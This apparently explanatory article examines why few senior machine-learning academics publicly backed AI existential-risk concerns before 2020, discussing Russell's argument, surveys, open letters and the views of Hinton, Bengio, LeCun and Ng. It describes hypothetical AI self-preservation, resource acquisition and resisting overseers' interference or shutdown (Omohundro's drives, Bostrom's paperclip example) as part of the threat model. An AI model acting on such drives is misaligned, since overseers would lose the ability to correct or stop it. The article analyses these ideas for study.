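# Why few senior machine learning academics backed concerns about existential risk from AI before 2020

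## The argument that AI could destroy humanity, and who was being asked to back it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. Mathematicians and computer scientists have raised the possibility since the 1950s, but before 2020 very few leading professors of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, said in public that it deserved serious attention. From 2023 several of the most cited among them, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said that it did. Their earlier reticence needs explaining because the argument had been in print for years, and a co-author of the standard AI textbook had written one of its clearest versions.

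### Russell's version of the argument

That co-author is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gave the argument in a few sentences in an online discussion that November. In 2016 a group of survey researchers showed an excerpt to machine learning researchers and asked whether it pointed at an important problem. AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts about AI, reproduces the wording in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

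In the excerpt, Russell uses the idea of a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. By his definition, a machine makes high-quality decisions if its actions lead to high expected scores. He attributes the danger to this decision-making ability alone, not to "spooky emergent consciousness", given two conditions. The first is that the utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to specify. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to continue existing and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it complete whatever task it has.

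Russell then adds a point from the mathematics of optimization. When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the solution. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

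A bottle factory makes a convenient small example. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined one whose owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsalable bottles. Some invented figures show the mechanism. Let the factory make up to 1,000,000 bottles a month at 10 cents each, and let customers buy at most 200,000 a month at 20 cents each. If *q* is monthly output, the owner's monthly profit in dollars is

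profit(*q*) = 0.20 × min(*q*, 200,000) − 0.10 × *q*.

The owner would choose *q* = 200,000 and earn $20,000 a month. A program that maximizes only *q* would choose 1,000,000 and lose $60,000 a month. An owner with $360,000 in savings would run out of money in six months and have 4.8 million bottles in the yard.

The objective in this example includes bottles but not money. Money therefore has a weight of zero, and the program will give up any amount of it for one more bottle. The colour of the factory gate also has a weight of zero, but repainting the gate produces no bottles, so the program leaves it alone. Russell writes "often" rather than "always" because an omitted variable goes to an extreme only when changing it helps the objective, even slightly.

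If the plant could make only 200,000 bottles a month, the same program, with the same faulty objective, would do exactly what the owner wants. The fault shows up only when capacity grows, so people who accept Russell's argument are not much reassured when weak systems behave well.

Illustrating Russell's second condition takes a more capable bottle program, one that can model the world around it and rank long plans by the number of bottles they yield. A factory that has been shut down yields none, so the program would favor plans that keep it running, even if nobody had written self-preservation into its code. It would also favor plans that bring in more glass, electricity and credit, and would protect the owner's money while that money was useful for making bottles. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, traces this part of the argument to the computer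 scientist Steve Omohundro, who in 2008 described self-preservation, resource acquisition and resistance to having its goal changed as "drives" that would emerge in almost any goal-seeking system. The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a superintelligent system with the task of maximizing paperclip production. It turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory and stops its overseers from interfering because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

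One obvious reply to the argument is that people could switch the machine off. Wiener had already considered this, and wrote that if a machine acts on its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Another obvious reply is that people could give the machine a more modest objective. Bostrom's answer, in Burden's account, is that a system told to make one million paperclips and then shut down can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to go on counting with ever more equipment. This answer works only if the system maximizes expected utility without limit, and Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave that way. Whether advanced AI systems would is an open question, and much of the technical disagreement about the argument depends on the answer.

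Other critics disliked the whole framing. Russell was contributing to a discussion of *The Myth Of AI*, a talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) responded to public alarm from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Lanier compared the expectation of an all-powerful machine to a religious belief and argued that the danger lies in whatever acts on the physical world. In his example, a swarm of cheap killer drones is equally deadly whether teenagers or an algorithm direct it, so society should control the drones. This is sensible advice about drones, but it does less to answer Russell's second condition, which concerns a system capable of acquiring such equipment for itself. Lanier's reply to that was partly that no algorithm good enough to run the drones existed "for the time being". Russell's excerpt gives no date, so a reader could accept every step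 of it and still think the problem was a century away.

The argument was in one respect awkward for AI researchers to dismiss, because Russell built it from their own field's assumptions. In another piece for Edge, the website that hosted the discussion, he observed that AI had followed operations research, statistics and economics in treating the utility function as something that comes from outside. On that view, a machine's bad decisions were the fault of the function, and so somebody else's concern. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this the "standard model" of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine pursues it. He objects that people are bad at defining objectives, and that this matters more as machines get better at achieving them.

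### Where the argument came from

Little of this was new in 2014. Turing's 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, ends by predicting that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned readers of *Science* in 1960 to be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really desired. The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) nevertheless opens by asserting that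 human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine.

In the 2000s the people who developed these ideas worked mostly outside computer science departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a safe superhuman AI itself. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog that started in 2006, formed the basis of LessWrong, an online community where much of the discussion took place. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes the work of this period as closely tied to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to transform human beings through technology. Bostrom collected the arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Bill Gates and Musk praised. By the time Russell wrote, an AI researcher was therefore likely to hear the argument from futurists,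 philosophers and billionaires, even though some of the founders of computing had raised it earlier.

### The field and its leading figures

AI researchers came from different traditions, which affected how natural Russell's argument sounded to them. In symbolic AI, which dates from around 1960, researchers write knowledge as logical statements, and programs use rules to derive conclusions from them. Statistical machine learning replaces much of this hand-written knowledge with data. A programmer supplies labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and an algorithm finds a model that predicts the labels of new ones. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple, connected computing units. Neural networks were decades old, but from 2012 better hardware let researchers train much larger ones, which soon outperformed other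 methods at recognizing images and speech and translating text.

Russell's argument uses the vocabulary of agents, utilities and plans, which was familiar to people who built systems of that sort. A typical deep learning researcher in 2014 might instead have been training a network to label photographs. That training also optimizes an objective, the average error on a set of examples, but the finished network only produces labels. It makes no plans and has nothing to gain from electricity. The closest match in machine learning was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, and its successes then were mainly in games. Many deep learning researchers may well have thought the argument described some other kind of machine.

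Russell, who was making the case for existential risk, was himself sceptical of deep learning, the method that had made his colleagues famous. As late as 2022 he expected the field to swing back from pure deep learning towards systems with foundations in logic and probability, although he acknowledged that many colleagues disagreed.

Five researchers come up repeatedly below. Geoffrey Hinton worked at the University of Toronto and, from 2013, also at Google. He, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever wrote the 2012 image classification paper that set off the deep learning boom. Yoshua Bengio built one of the largest academic deep learning groups, at the University of Montreal. Yann LeCun, of New York University, in the late 1980s developed networks that could read handwritten digits, and in 2013 he became the head of AI research at Facebook. Andrew Ng, of Stanford, helped start Google's deep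 learning team and later ran AI research at the Chinese company Baidu. In 2000 he and Russell had published a paper on how a machine might infer a person's objectives from their behaviour. Russell wrote, with Peter Norvig, the AI textbook that most universities use, but the NZ Herald still described him as "something of an outlier in the AI community" for warning about the dangers of AI.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Their opinions would have counted most with journalists or politicians who wanted to know whether AI was dangerous.

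### Believing, prioritizing and speaking

Here, a senior machine learning academic is a full professor or a researcher of equal standing whose reputation rests on work in machine learning. People with industry posts can qualify, so LeCun counts. Bostrom, Hawking and Musk were influential but do not count, because their reputations rest on other work. Backing means saying in public, under one's own name, that existential risk from AI deserves serious attention now. The period ends with 2019, shortly before OpenAI released its large language model GPT-3 in 2020 and almost three years before ChatGPT.

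Backing concerns about existential risk takes more than believing the risk is real. A researcher can believe that and still think work on it should wait, or think it is urgent and say nothing. Much of the argument about what "AI experts" believed before 2020 fails to separate these positions, with one side citing surveys in which researchers acknowledged the risk and the other citing famous researchers who dismissed it.

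*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to all 1,634 researchers who published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, of whom 352 responded. The answers below, to two questions about Russell's argument, show fairly clearly the difference between believing the argument and treating it as a priority.

| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Share | How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | Share |
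|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Very important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% |

So 70% thought the problem Russell described was at least moderately important, and 63% thought work on it was less valuable for now than work on other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% of them (70 + 63 − 100) held both views.

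On another question, 48% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, and only 12% wanted a lower one. But according to AI Impacts, the examples of safety research shown to respondents ranged from making algorithms easier to interpret to policy research on spreading the benefits of AI, and long-term existential risk was only one of several. Respondents could therefore have supported more safety research without considering human extinction.

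The survey's responses were confidential, so it provides no evidence of public backing. It is also a weak guide to the views of senior academics, because the median respondent had a career of six years. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found that respondents had started their doctorates more recently (8.6 years earlier on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,740 against 4,530). They call these differences small, which is fair for a survey of the whole field, but the differences skew the sample away from the field's most eminent members. Evidence of full professors' views therefore has to come mainly from what they said and signed.

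Six explanations have been proposed for why so few senior machine learning academics backed the concern. Some are about what researchers believed or prioritized, and others are about their willingness to speak. The explanations are that human-level AI seemed too distant to matter yet; that researchers remembered the "AI winters", when broken promises lost the field money and respect; that speaking up could damage a reputation; that researchers distrusted arguments that no experiment could test; that the subject offered few problems that anyone could solve and publish; and that funders, employers and the researchers themselves had a stake in AI's continued progress.

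## What senior researchers said and signed before 2020

Between 2009 and 2017, prominent AI researchers put their names to four public texts about the long-term future of their field. All four are milder than what Russell wrote in 2014. The strongest, the Asilomar principles of 2017, mentions existential risk once, in the 21st of 23 principles. Anonymous surveys from the same period found noticeably more concern, though mostly among researchers earlier in their careers.

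### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. That year he set up a panel to consider where AI might lead. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Several were well known in machine learning, including Tom Mitchell, Tom Dietterich, David McAllester, Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun did not take part.

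The members corresponded for several months and then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where molecular biologists had discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975. One of three subgroups dealt with the pace of progress, public concerns and control. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that participants were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. Its members still saw value in more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

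The chairs saw only a limited parallel with 1975, when biologists had just learned to modify genetic material and had halted some of their experiments. AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing, and some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, who were reading books such as Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

Horvitz and Selman do not say how many people held each view, or mention that McAllester, who led the long-term subgroup, was less relaxed than its conclusions suggest. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he explains that he was uncomfortable claiming 99% certainty that people were safe for fifty years, because "that feels like hubris to me". Selman remembers the prevailing attitude as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". McAllester's dissent was modest, since it committed him only to thinking that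 the chance of disaster might be above 1%. Many researchers later gave figures of that size in anonymous surveys.

### The open letter of January 2015

Opinion shifted somewhat over the next five years. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist". He now saw a change among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. Researchers had spent decades on programs that could plan and reason, but people had to describe the world to those programs. Once a camera and a neural network could provide the description, the older techniques became much more useful.

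Russell began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his 2015 essay *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, quotes Russell's warning that capable machines with the wrong values could lead to problems, "perhaps even species-ending problems". Dafoe and Russell (2016) stated their position in the headline of *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Only Russell was a senior AI researcher, since Allan Dafoe is a political scientist.

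The letter that Russell's colleagues signed in January 2015 was much milder. It came out of a closed meeting in Puerto Rico, where the Future of Life Institute, a new organization led by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought together AI researchers, legal scholars and people who worked on AI safety. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, reported over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. The number of signatories later passed 11,000.

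The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommends more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", by which it means that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It calls this research "both important and timely". It describes the potential benefits of AI as "huge" and the drawbacks as "potential pitfalls", and does not use the words "risk", "danger" or "extinction".

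Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed the letter. So did Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Dietterich, by then president of AAAI; Leslie Kaelbling of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*; and Sutskever, Hinton's former student, who was at Google. The institute's list of prominent signatories does not include Ng. If signing this letter counted as backing concerns about existential risk, it would be hard to say that few senior academics backed them.

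The letter refers readers to a longer document for details. Its published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), begins with short-term topics such as unemployment, liability for accidents with self-driving cars, privacy, autonomous weapons and software verification. It then turns to the long term, where it restates much of Russell's argument in technical language and proposes research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction.

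"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the 2015 open letter, argues that safety research is justified even if disaster is unlikely. It compares the research to home insurance, which is worth a modest price if the chance of a fire is small but not negligible. It also quotes at some length the 2009 AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A researcher who wanted safer cars and one who feared human extinction could both sign the letter in good conscience, so a signature does not show which of these concerns the signer had.

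Some people almost certainly signed because the wording was mild. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, signed the letter, although The New Yorker reported that he had dismissed dystopian views of AI as a "Frankenstein complex". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, also signed. In the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), he says he is much more worried about job losses than about Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. It is hard to imagine either of them signing a statement that AI might cause human extinction.

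The letter's wording cannot have been all that mattered, because its origins were public. *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (University of Washington, 2015) described the institute behind it as a volunteer organization that sought to lessen existential risks and was focusing on those from human-level AI. Researchers who wanted nothing to do with that subject had an obvious reason not to sign, but Weld, Etzioni and LeCun did.

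Senior researchers also signed a second open letter from the Future of Life Institute, published in July 2015, which called a military AI arms race "a bad idea" and demanded a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Portside's reprint of the letter, *Autonomous Weapons*, lists Mitchell, LeCun, Horvitz and Etzioni among the signatories. They were willing to ask governments publicly to prohibit something, at least when they thought the danger was close and the ban would not restrict their own research. Selman expected that AI researchers could agree to ban lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder.

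There was no second version of the January letter, identical except for a sentence about extinction, so we can't cleanly test how the wording affected who signed. I think it would be unfair to researchers like Hinton to assume that they signed only because the letter was vague.

Some of them may also have signed a blunter text. Their own remarks from these years, discussed below, are a better guide to their views than their signatures.

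### Stanford's 2016 report and the Asilomar principles

Horvitz later set up a study at Stanford University that is meant to report on AI at intervals for a century. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the study back to the 2009 panel. His plans for it included loss of control as a topic. In a passage that Russell and colleagues quote, he asked whether superintelligences that do not act as humans wish could one day threaten humanity, and what research would help to address that possibility.

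The study's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016 and had a narrower scope. A panel of 17 people led by Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

The word "imminent" limits this sentence a good deal, though journalists could easily take it as a verdict against existential risk. Somebody who expected human-level AI in 2070 and thought it might well be catastrophic could agree with the sentence. Three of the panel's members, Etzioni, David Parkes and Kevin Leyton-Brown, had signed the open letter the year before, and the two positions were consistent.

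The Asilomar principles came from another Future of Life Institute conference, held in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met. The organizers collected opinions on how society should manage AI, condensed them into draft principles and surveyed the participants before they arrived. At the conference, small groups revised the drafts and sometimes wrote several competing versions of one principle. The Future of Life Institute then polled the participants on each version and kept only principles that at least 90% of them supported.

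This procedure favours cautious wording, because objections from more than a tenth of the participants were enough to exclude a sentence, however strongly the rest supported it. The "capability caution" principle, for instance, says only that without a consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Weld agreed with it as a scientist but complained that it seemed to imply an immediate danger from superhuman AI, which he considered a distraction from more pressing problems.

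Only Principle 21 mentions existential risk. Its signatories endorsed planning and mitigation against the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. Because of that last condition, researchers with very different estimates of the risk could all sign. If one put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and another put it at one in twenty, and they agreed about how bad it would be, the second researcher's expected loss would be 50,000 times the first's. Signing this principle still comes closer to backing concerns about existential risk than signing the 2015 letter did, because signatories accepted existential risk as a legitimate thing to plan for.

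### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

The three future Turing Award winners signed the same letter in 2015, but they disagreed about the argument behind it.

Hinton accepted more of the concern about existential risk than his reputation at the time suggested. The New Yorker's reporter found him talking with Bostrom after a meeting at the Royal Society in London. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and he put himself "in the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked what he meant, Hinton answered that political systems would use AI to terrorize people. He admitted that he continued the research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". The reporter then asked whether people could control such a system. Hinton replied that there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence", except for babies and their mothers.

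In that sentence, Hinton, the most famous researcher in deep learning, stated the central worry about existential risk eight years before he made it his main public message. This does not count as backing, because he did not say that anyone should act on it yet. But it is good evidence that he had thought about the problem and did not find it absurd.

Bengio was more dismissive at first. He told Knight (2016), in the interview *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that people were "grossly overestimating" the progress in AI and that machines were "still so stupid". Asked about systems that improve themselves and escape control, he answered that machine learning did not work like that, because programs learned slowly from millions of examples and only in very specialized ways. He agreed that people ought to discuss the eventual consequences of AI, but his worry for the foreseeable future was misuse,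 such as military applications, manipulative advertising and the loss of jobs.

A year later, Bengio's position had shifted a little. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), he confirmed that before the Asilomar conference he had not thought about AI safety as much and had not really known the people who worked on it. The discussions left "a strong impression", and he found Russell's technical proposals inspiring. He signed the principles, although he did not agree with all the wording, because he thought researchers had some authority and should use it.

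Under the principle on value alignment, AI systems should have goals that people can be assured will match human values. Bengio thought "assured" was too strong, since perfect alignment might be impossible, and would have preferred a promise to do one's best. His largest concern was still that people would use AI irresponsibly or for their own gain. Of the three, he came closest to backing concerns about existential risk before 2020, although a reader of the interview would have come away thinking mainly about inequality and weapons.

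LeCun rejected the argument itself. In September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*, arguing that "intelligence per se does not generate the drive for domination". In their view, evolution gave animals the drive to survive and gave some the drive to dominate, and an AI system that did not evolve would have these drives only if somebody built them in.

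This is an objection to Russell's second condition, although Russell argues that self-preservation follows from the task itself, not from any instinct. Hinton's position depended heavily on when human-level AI would arrive, but LeCun's would have been the same even if it were ten years away.

### Alexander's list of concerned researchers

Newspapers and magazines in 2015 often reported that real AI researchers were not worried, and tended to quote Ng and LeCun. Alexander wrote *AI Researchers On AI Risk* in reply. He listed researchers in AI and machine learning who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligence, or both. Each was either a full professor with many highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist in industry. He found ten, not counting Turing and Good, who were dead.

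The table uses the stricter definitions used here. The second column is a judgement about what each person was mainly known for in 2015, and a few entries could reasonably be reversed.

| Researcher | Senior in machine learning? | Position in Alexander's quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Yes, on a broad reading | Control and safety should become central to AI |
| David McAllester | Yes | Prudent to consider how to make AI friendly |
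| Marcus Hutter | Yes | Predicts competing superintelligent agents; mentions drastic consequences |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Yes | Calls Russell's concerns reasonable; expects agents with different goals to compete |
| Richard Sutton | Yes | AIs will escape human control; society needs mechanisms so that this works out well |
| Shane Legg | Arguably, as a co-founder of DeepMind | Careful preparation might avert disaster |
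| Steve Omohundro | Formerly a professor; ran a think tank | Understanding AI "drives" is essential |
| Murray Shanahan | No, mainly cognitive robotics | Superintelligence is an existential threat and an opportunity |
| Andrew Davison | No, mainly robot vision | Scientists and the public should be discussing superhuman AI |
| Hans Moravec | No, robotics | Welcomes robots as humanity's heirs |

Five of the ten were senior in machine learning, or six if Legg is counted. Only Russell, McAllester and Legg clearly said that the danger required work in advance. Sutton is a borderline case because he wanted social and legal mechanisms to make the transition go well, but also thought it inevitable that "conventional humans will be less important". Hutter and Schmidhuber were mostly predicting what superintelligent machines would do, and they met Alexander's criteria because a strong prediction was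 enough.

The list refutes the claim that no real AI researcher took the risk seriously, as Alexander intended. It is also good evidence that backing was rare, because he was looking for concerned researchers, used a wide definition, and asked readers to name anyone important he had missed. He did not think the field had split into two camps. Sceptics kept repeating that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic, and he and the people he called the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed with both points.

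### What researchers said anonymously

Three surveys before 2020 asked AI researchers, in confidence, how advanced AI would turn out for humanity.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first of these surveys in 2012 and 2013. They sent it to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. The first two groups had chosen to attend meetings about this sort of question, so the overall average is a poor guide to opinion in the field. The fourth group is the most useful here because its members were senior, although many worked outside machine learning.

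In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed authors from two conferences, giving each respondent a random selection of the questions. It asked those who received the question on long-run outcomes to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019.

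| Survey | Replies | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all four groups | 170 of 549 | 18% (mean) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 100 most cited only | 29 of 100 | 8% (mean) |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | 5% (median) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 of 3,030 | 2% (median) |

The means and medians are not directly comparable, because a few high answers can raise a mean substantially. If 26 of the 29 highly cited researchers had answered 2% and the other three had answered 60%, the mean would be 8% and the median 2%. Müller and Bostrom's result could therefore reflect either fairly widespread concern among eminent researchers or strong concern among a few of them.

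The median of 5% in 2016 means that at least half the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to something on the scale of human extinction, if human-level AI arrives. This is a high figure for people to give about the goal of their own field, but it may not be reliable. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes are likely to put a little in each, and 5% is a natural small number to choose. AI Impacts conceded that the answer might reflect respondents' misuse of small probabilities.

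Most survey respondents took Russell's problem seriously, but only 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, which the 2009 panel had doubted, was more likely than not to be broadly correct. Half gave the argument a 40% chance or less. Of the 74 respondents who described misunderstandings behind public concern about AI, 13 said that people underestimate how far off general AI is, and 11 named the idea that AI will control people or come into conflict with them.

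Support for more safety research was a poor indicator of fear of extinction. Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the share of respondents who wanted such research to have higher priority rose from 48% to 68%, while the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell.

Concern was still more common in the surveys than in public. When AI Impacts published the 2016 results, it remarked that one could not tell from public statements whether the worried researchers were a loud minority or the visible part of a much larger group. The survey results made the second more likely. By a strict measure, respondents privately backed the concern if they answered that work on Russell's problem was more valuable than other AI research, and only about 8% did. But if there were 300 senior machine learning academics in the world and they shared the respondents' opinions, about 25 of them would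 have held that view. Alexander found three who clearly said anything like it.

The weak step in this calculation is assuming that senior academics thought like conference authors, most of whom were students or early in their careers. The only anonymous figures for eminent researchers come from the 29 who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, and they may have replied because the subject already interested them. Alexander quotes more direct testimony from Russell, who said that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". Russell was in a good position to know, but he was trying to persuade his colleagues, and he did not name any of the people he described.

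## Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away

A researcher who thought human-level AI was fifty or five hundred years away could accept that Russell's problem was real and still see no reason to raise it in public. This is the most innocent of the six explanations, because it involves neither timidity nor self-interest. Hinton and Bengio, after changing their minds, also gave it as their own reason for not backing these concerns earlier.

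This explanation combines a belief that human-level AI was far off with an inference that such a distant danger need not concern anyone yet. Most senior researchers seem to have held the belief. The inference is shakier, and Russell, whose own timeline was fairly long, rejected it in print in 2016.

### What Hinton and Bengio said afterwards

In May 2023 Hinton told the *New York Times* that a few people had believed machines could become smarter than humans, but that he and most others had thought this was far off. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes his old estimate as "30 to 50 years or even longer away". His memory fits what he told Bostrom in 2015, which was that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, at least 55 years later.

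His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, although in an interview carried by Technology Times he would not rule out a year or two, or a hundred years. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but he was no longer confident that human-level AI was far off. The Spectator Australia quotes him as saying that for 49 of the 50 years he worked on the subject, he believed brains were better than the digital systems that imitated them. He seems to have based his old timeline on that belief more than on any calculation about the rate of progress.

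Hinton told Reuters the same month that the risk was "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now", as Fortune (2023) reported. He wanted work to start because the danger had come close, which is what we would expect if long timelines had kept him quiet earlier. Timelines probably don't explain all of his earlier reticence, because in 2015 he was already pessimistic about both control and politics, and such pessimism discourages campaigning however far off the danger seems.

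Bengio explained his earlier view in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023). He had read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) and understood the argument intellectually. He thought existential concerns deserved attention but would matter only in a distant future. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his own laboratory were so incompetent that he hardly felt threatened by them. He also expected society to benefit greatly from AI well before it posed any danger.

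Bengio first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than the failures did. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to build into neural networks. By August 2023, he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

He described the effect of this that autumn in an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, published as *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. He said that he had once supervised a student, David Krueger, who worried about existential risk, but that he had not paid much attention. Like many people in machine learning, he had thought the danger was "so far away that, well, what could we do?" Russell's book began to persuade him that making AI safe was harder than it looked. When he also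 came to expect human-level AI sooner, he said, it was like "one plus one equals two".

Bengio's case is the best single piece of evidence for this explanation. He encountered Russell's argument in 2019 and carried on as before. In 2023 he began warning the public after encountering much the same argument, this time with a nearer date for human-level AI. But other things had also changed by then. ChatGPT had made the danger vivid as well as near, and Bengio was no longer almost alone among his colleagues in discussing it.

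Bengio's old timeline was also fairly loose. He had written "decades to centuries", but when Lovely summarized it as 20 to 100 years, he answered "exactly". The low end of Lovely's range, 20 years, is the high end of Bengio's new one. People who change their minds may also remember the more respectable reasons for their old view. Bengio himself suspected that comfort had influenced his thinking, a possibility that belongs in the discussion of researchers' own stake in their work. But his remarks to Knight in 2016 about how stupid machines still were, made years before he changed his mind, fit his later account.

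### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

The best-known statement of the long-timelines view is Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which he made in several versions. In an interview published on 2 February 2015, *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks* (Garling, 2015), Ng called fears about "evil killer robots" overblown but did not mention Mars. He said that software was becoming more intelligent, but that this did not mean it was about to become sentient.

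Later that month, Ng told the website Fusion that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that in hundreds of years Mars might be crowded and polluted, and people might be dying there, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on that productively either. Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) dates the interview to 27 February, and Splinter's *The case against killer robots* has the full text.

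Ng was therefore making a claim about usefulness as well as one about dates, but the usefulness claim disappeared as he repeated the comparison. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he told a San Francisco conference in March 2016 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". Lynch (2017) reported the comparison again from a talk at Stanford. The shortened remark makes the worry sound silly, although Ng was originally explaining mostly how he chose to spend his own time.

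The Fusion interviewer had asked Ng about sentient AI in 40 years. Ng gave no date, but said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His evidence was that the best machine translation systems had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. This was a good reason to think that machines learned very differently from people, but a weaker reason to think that human-level AI was centuries away, because a method that learns inefficiently can still achieve a lot with enough data and computing power.

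### Etzioni's survey and the argument over it

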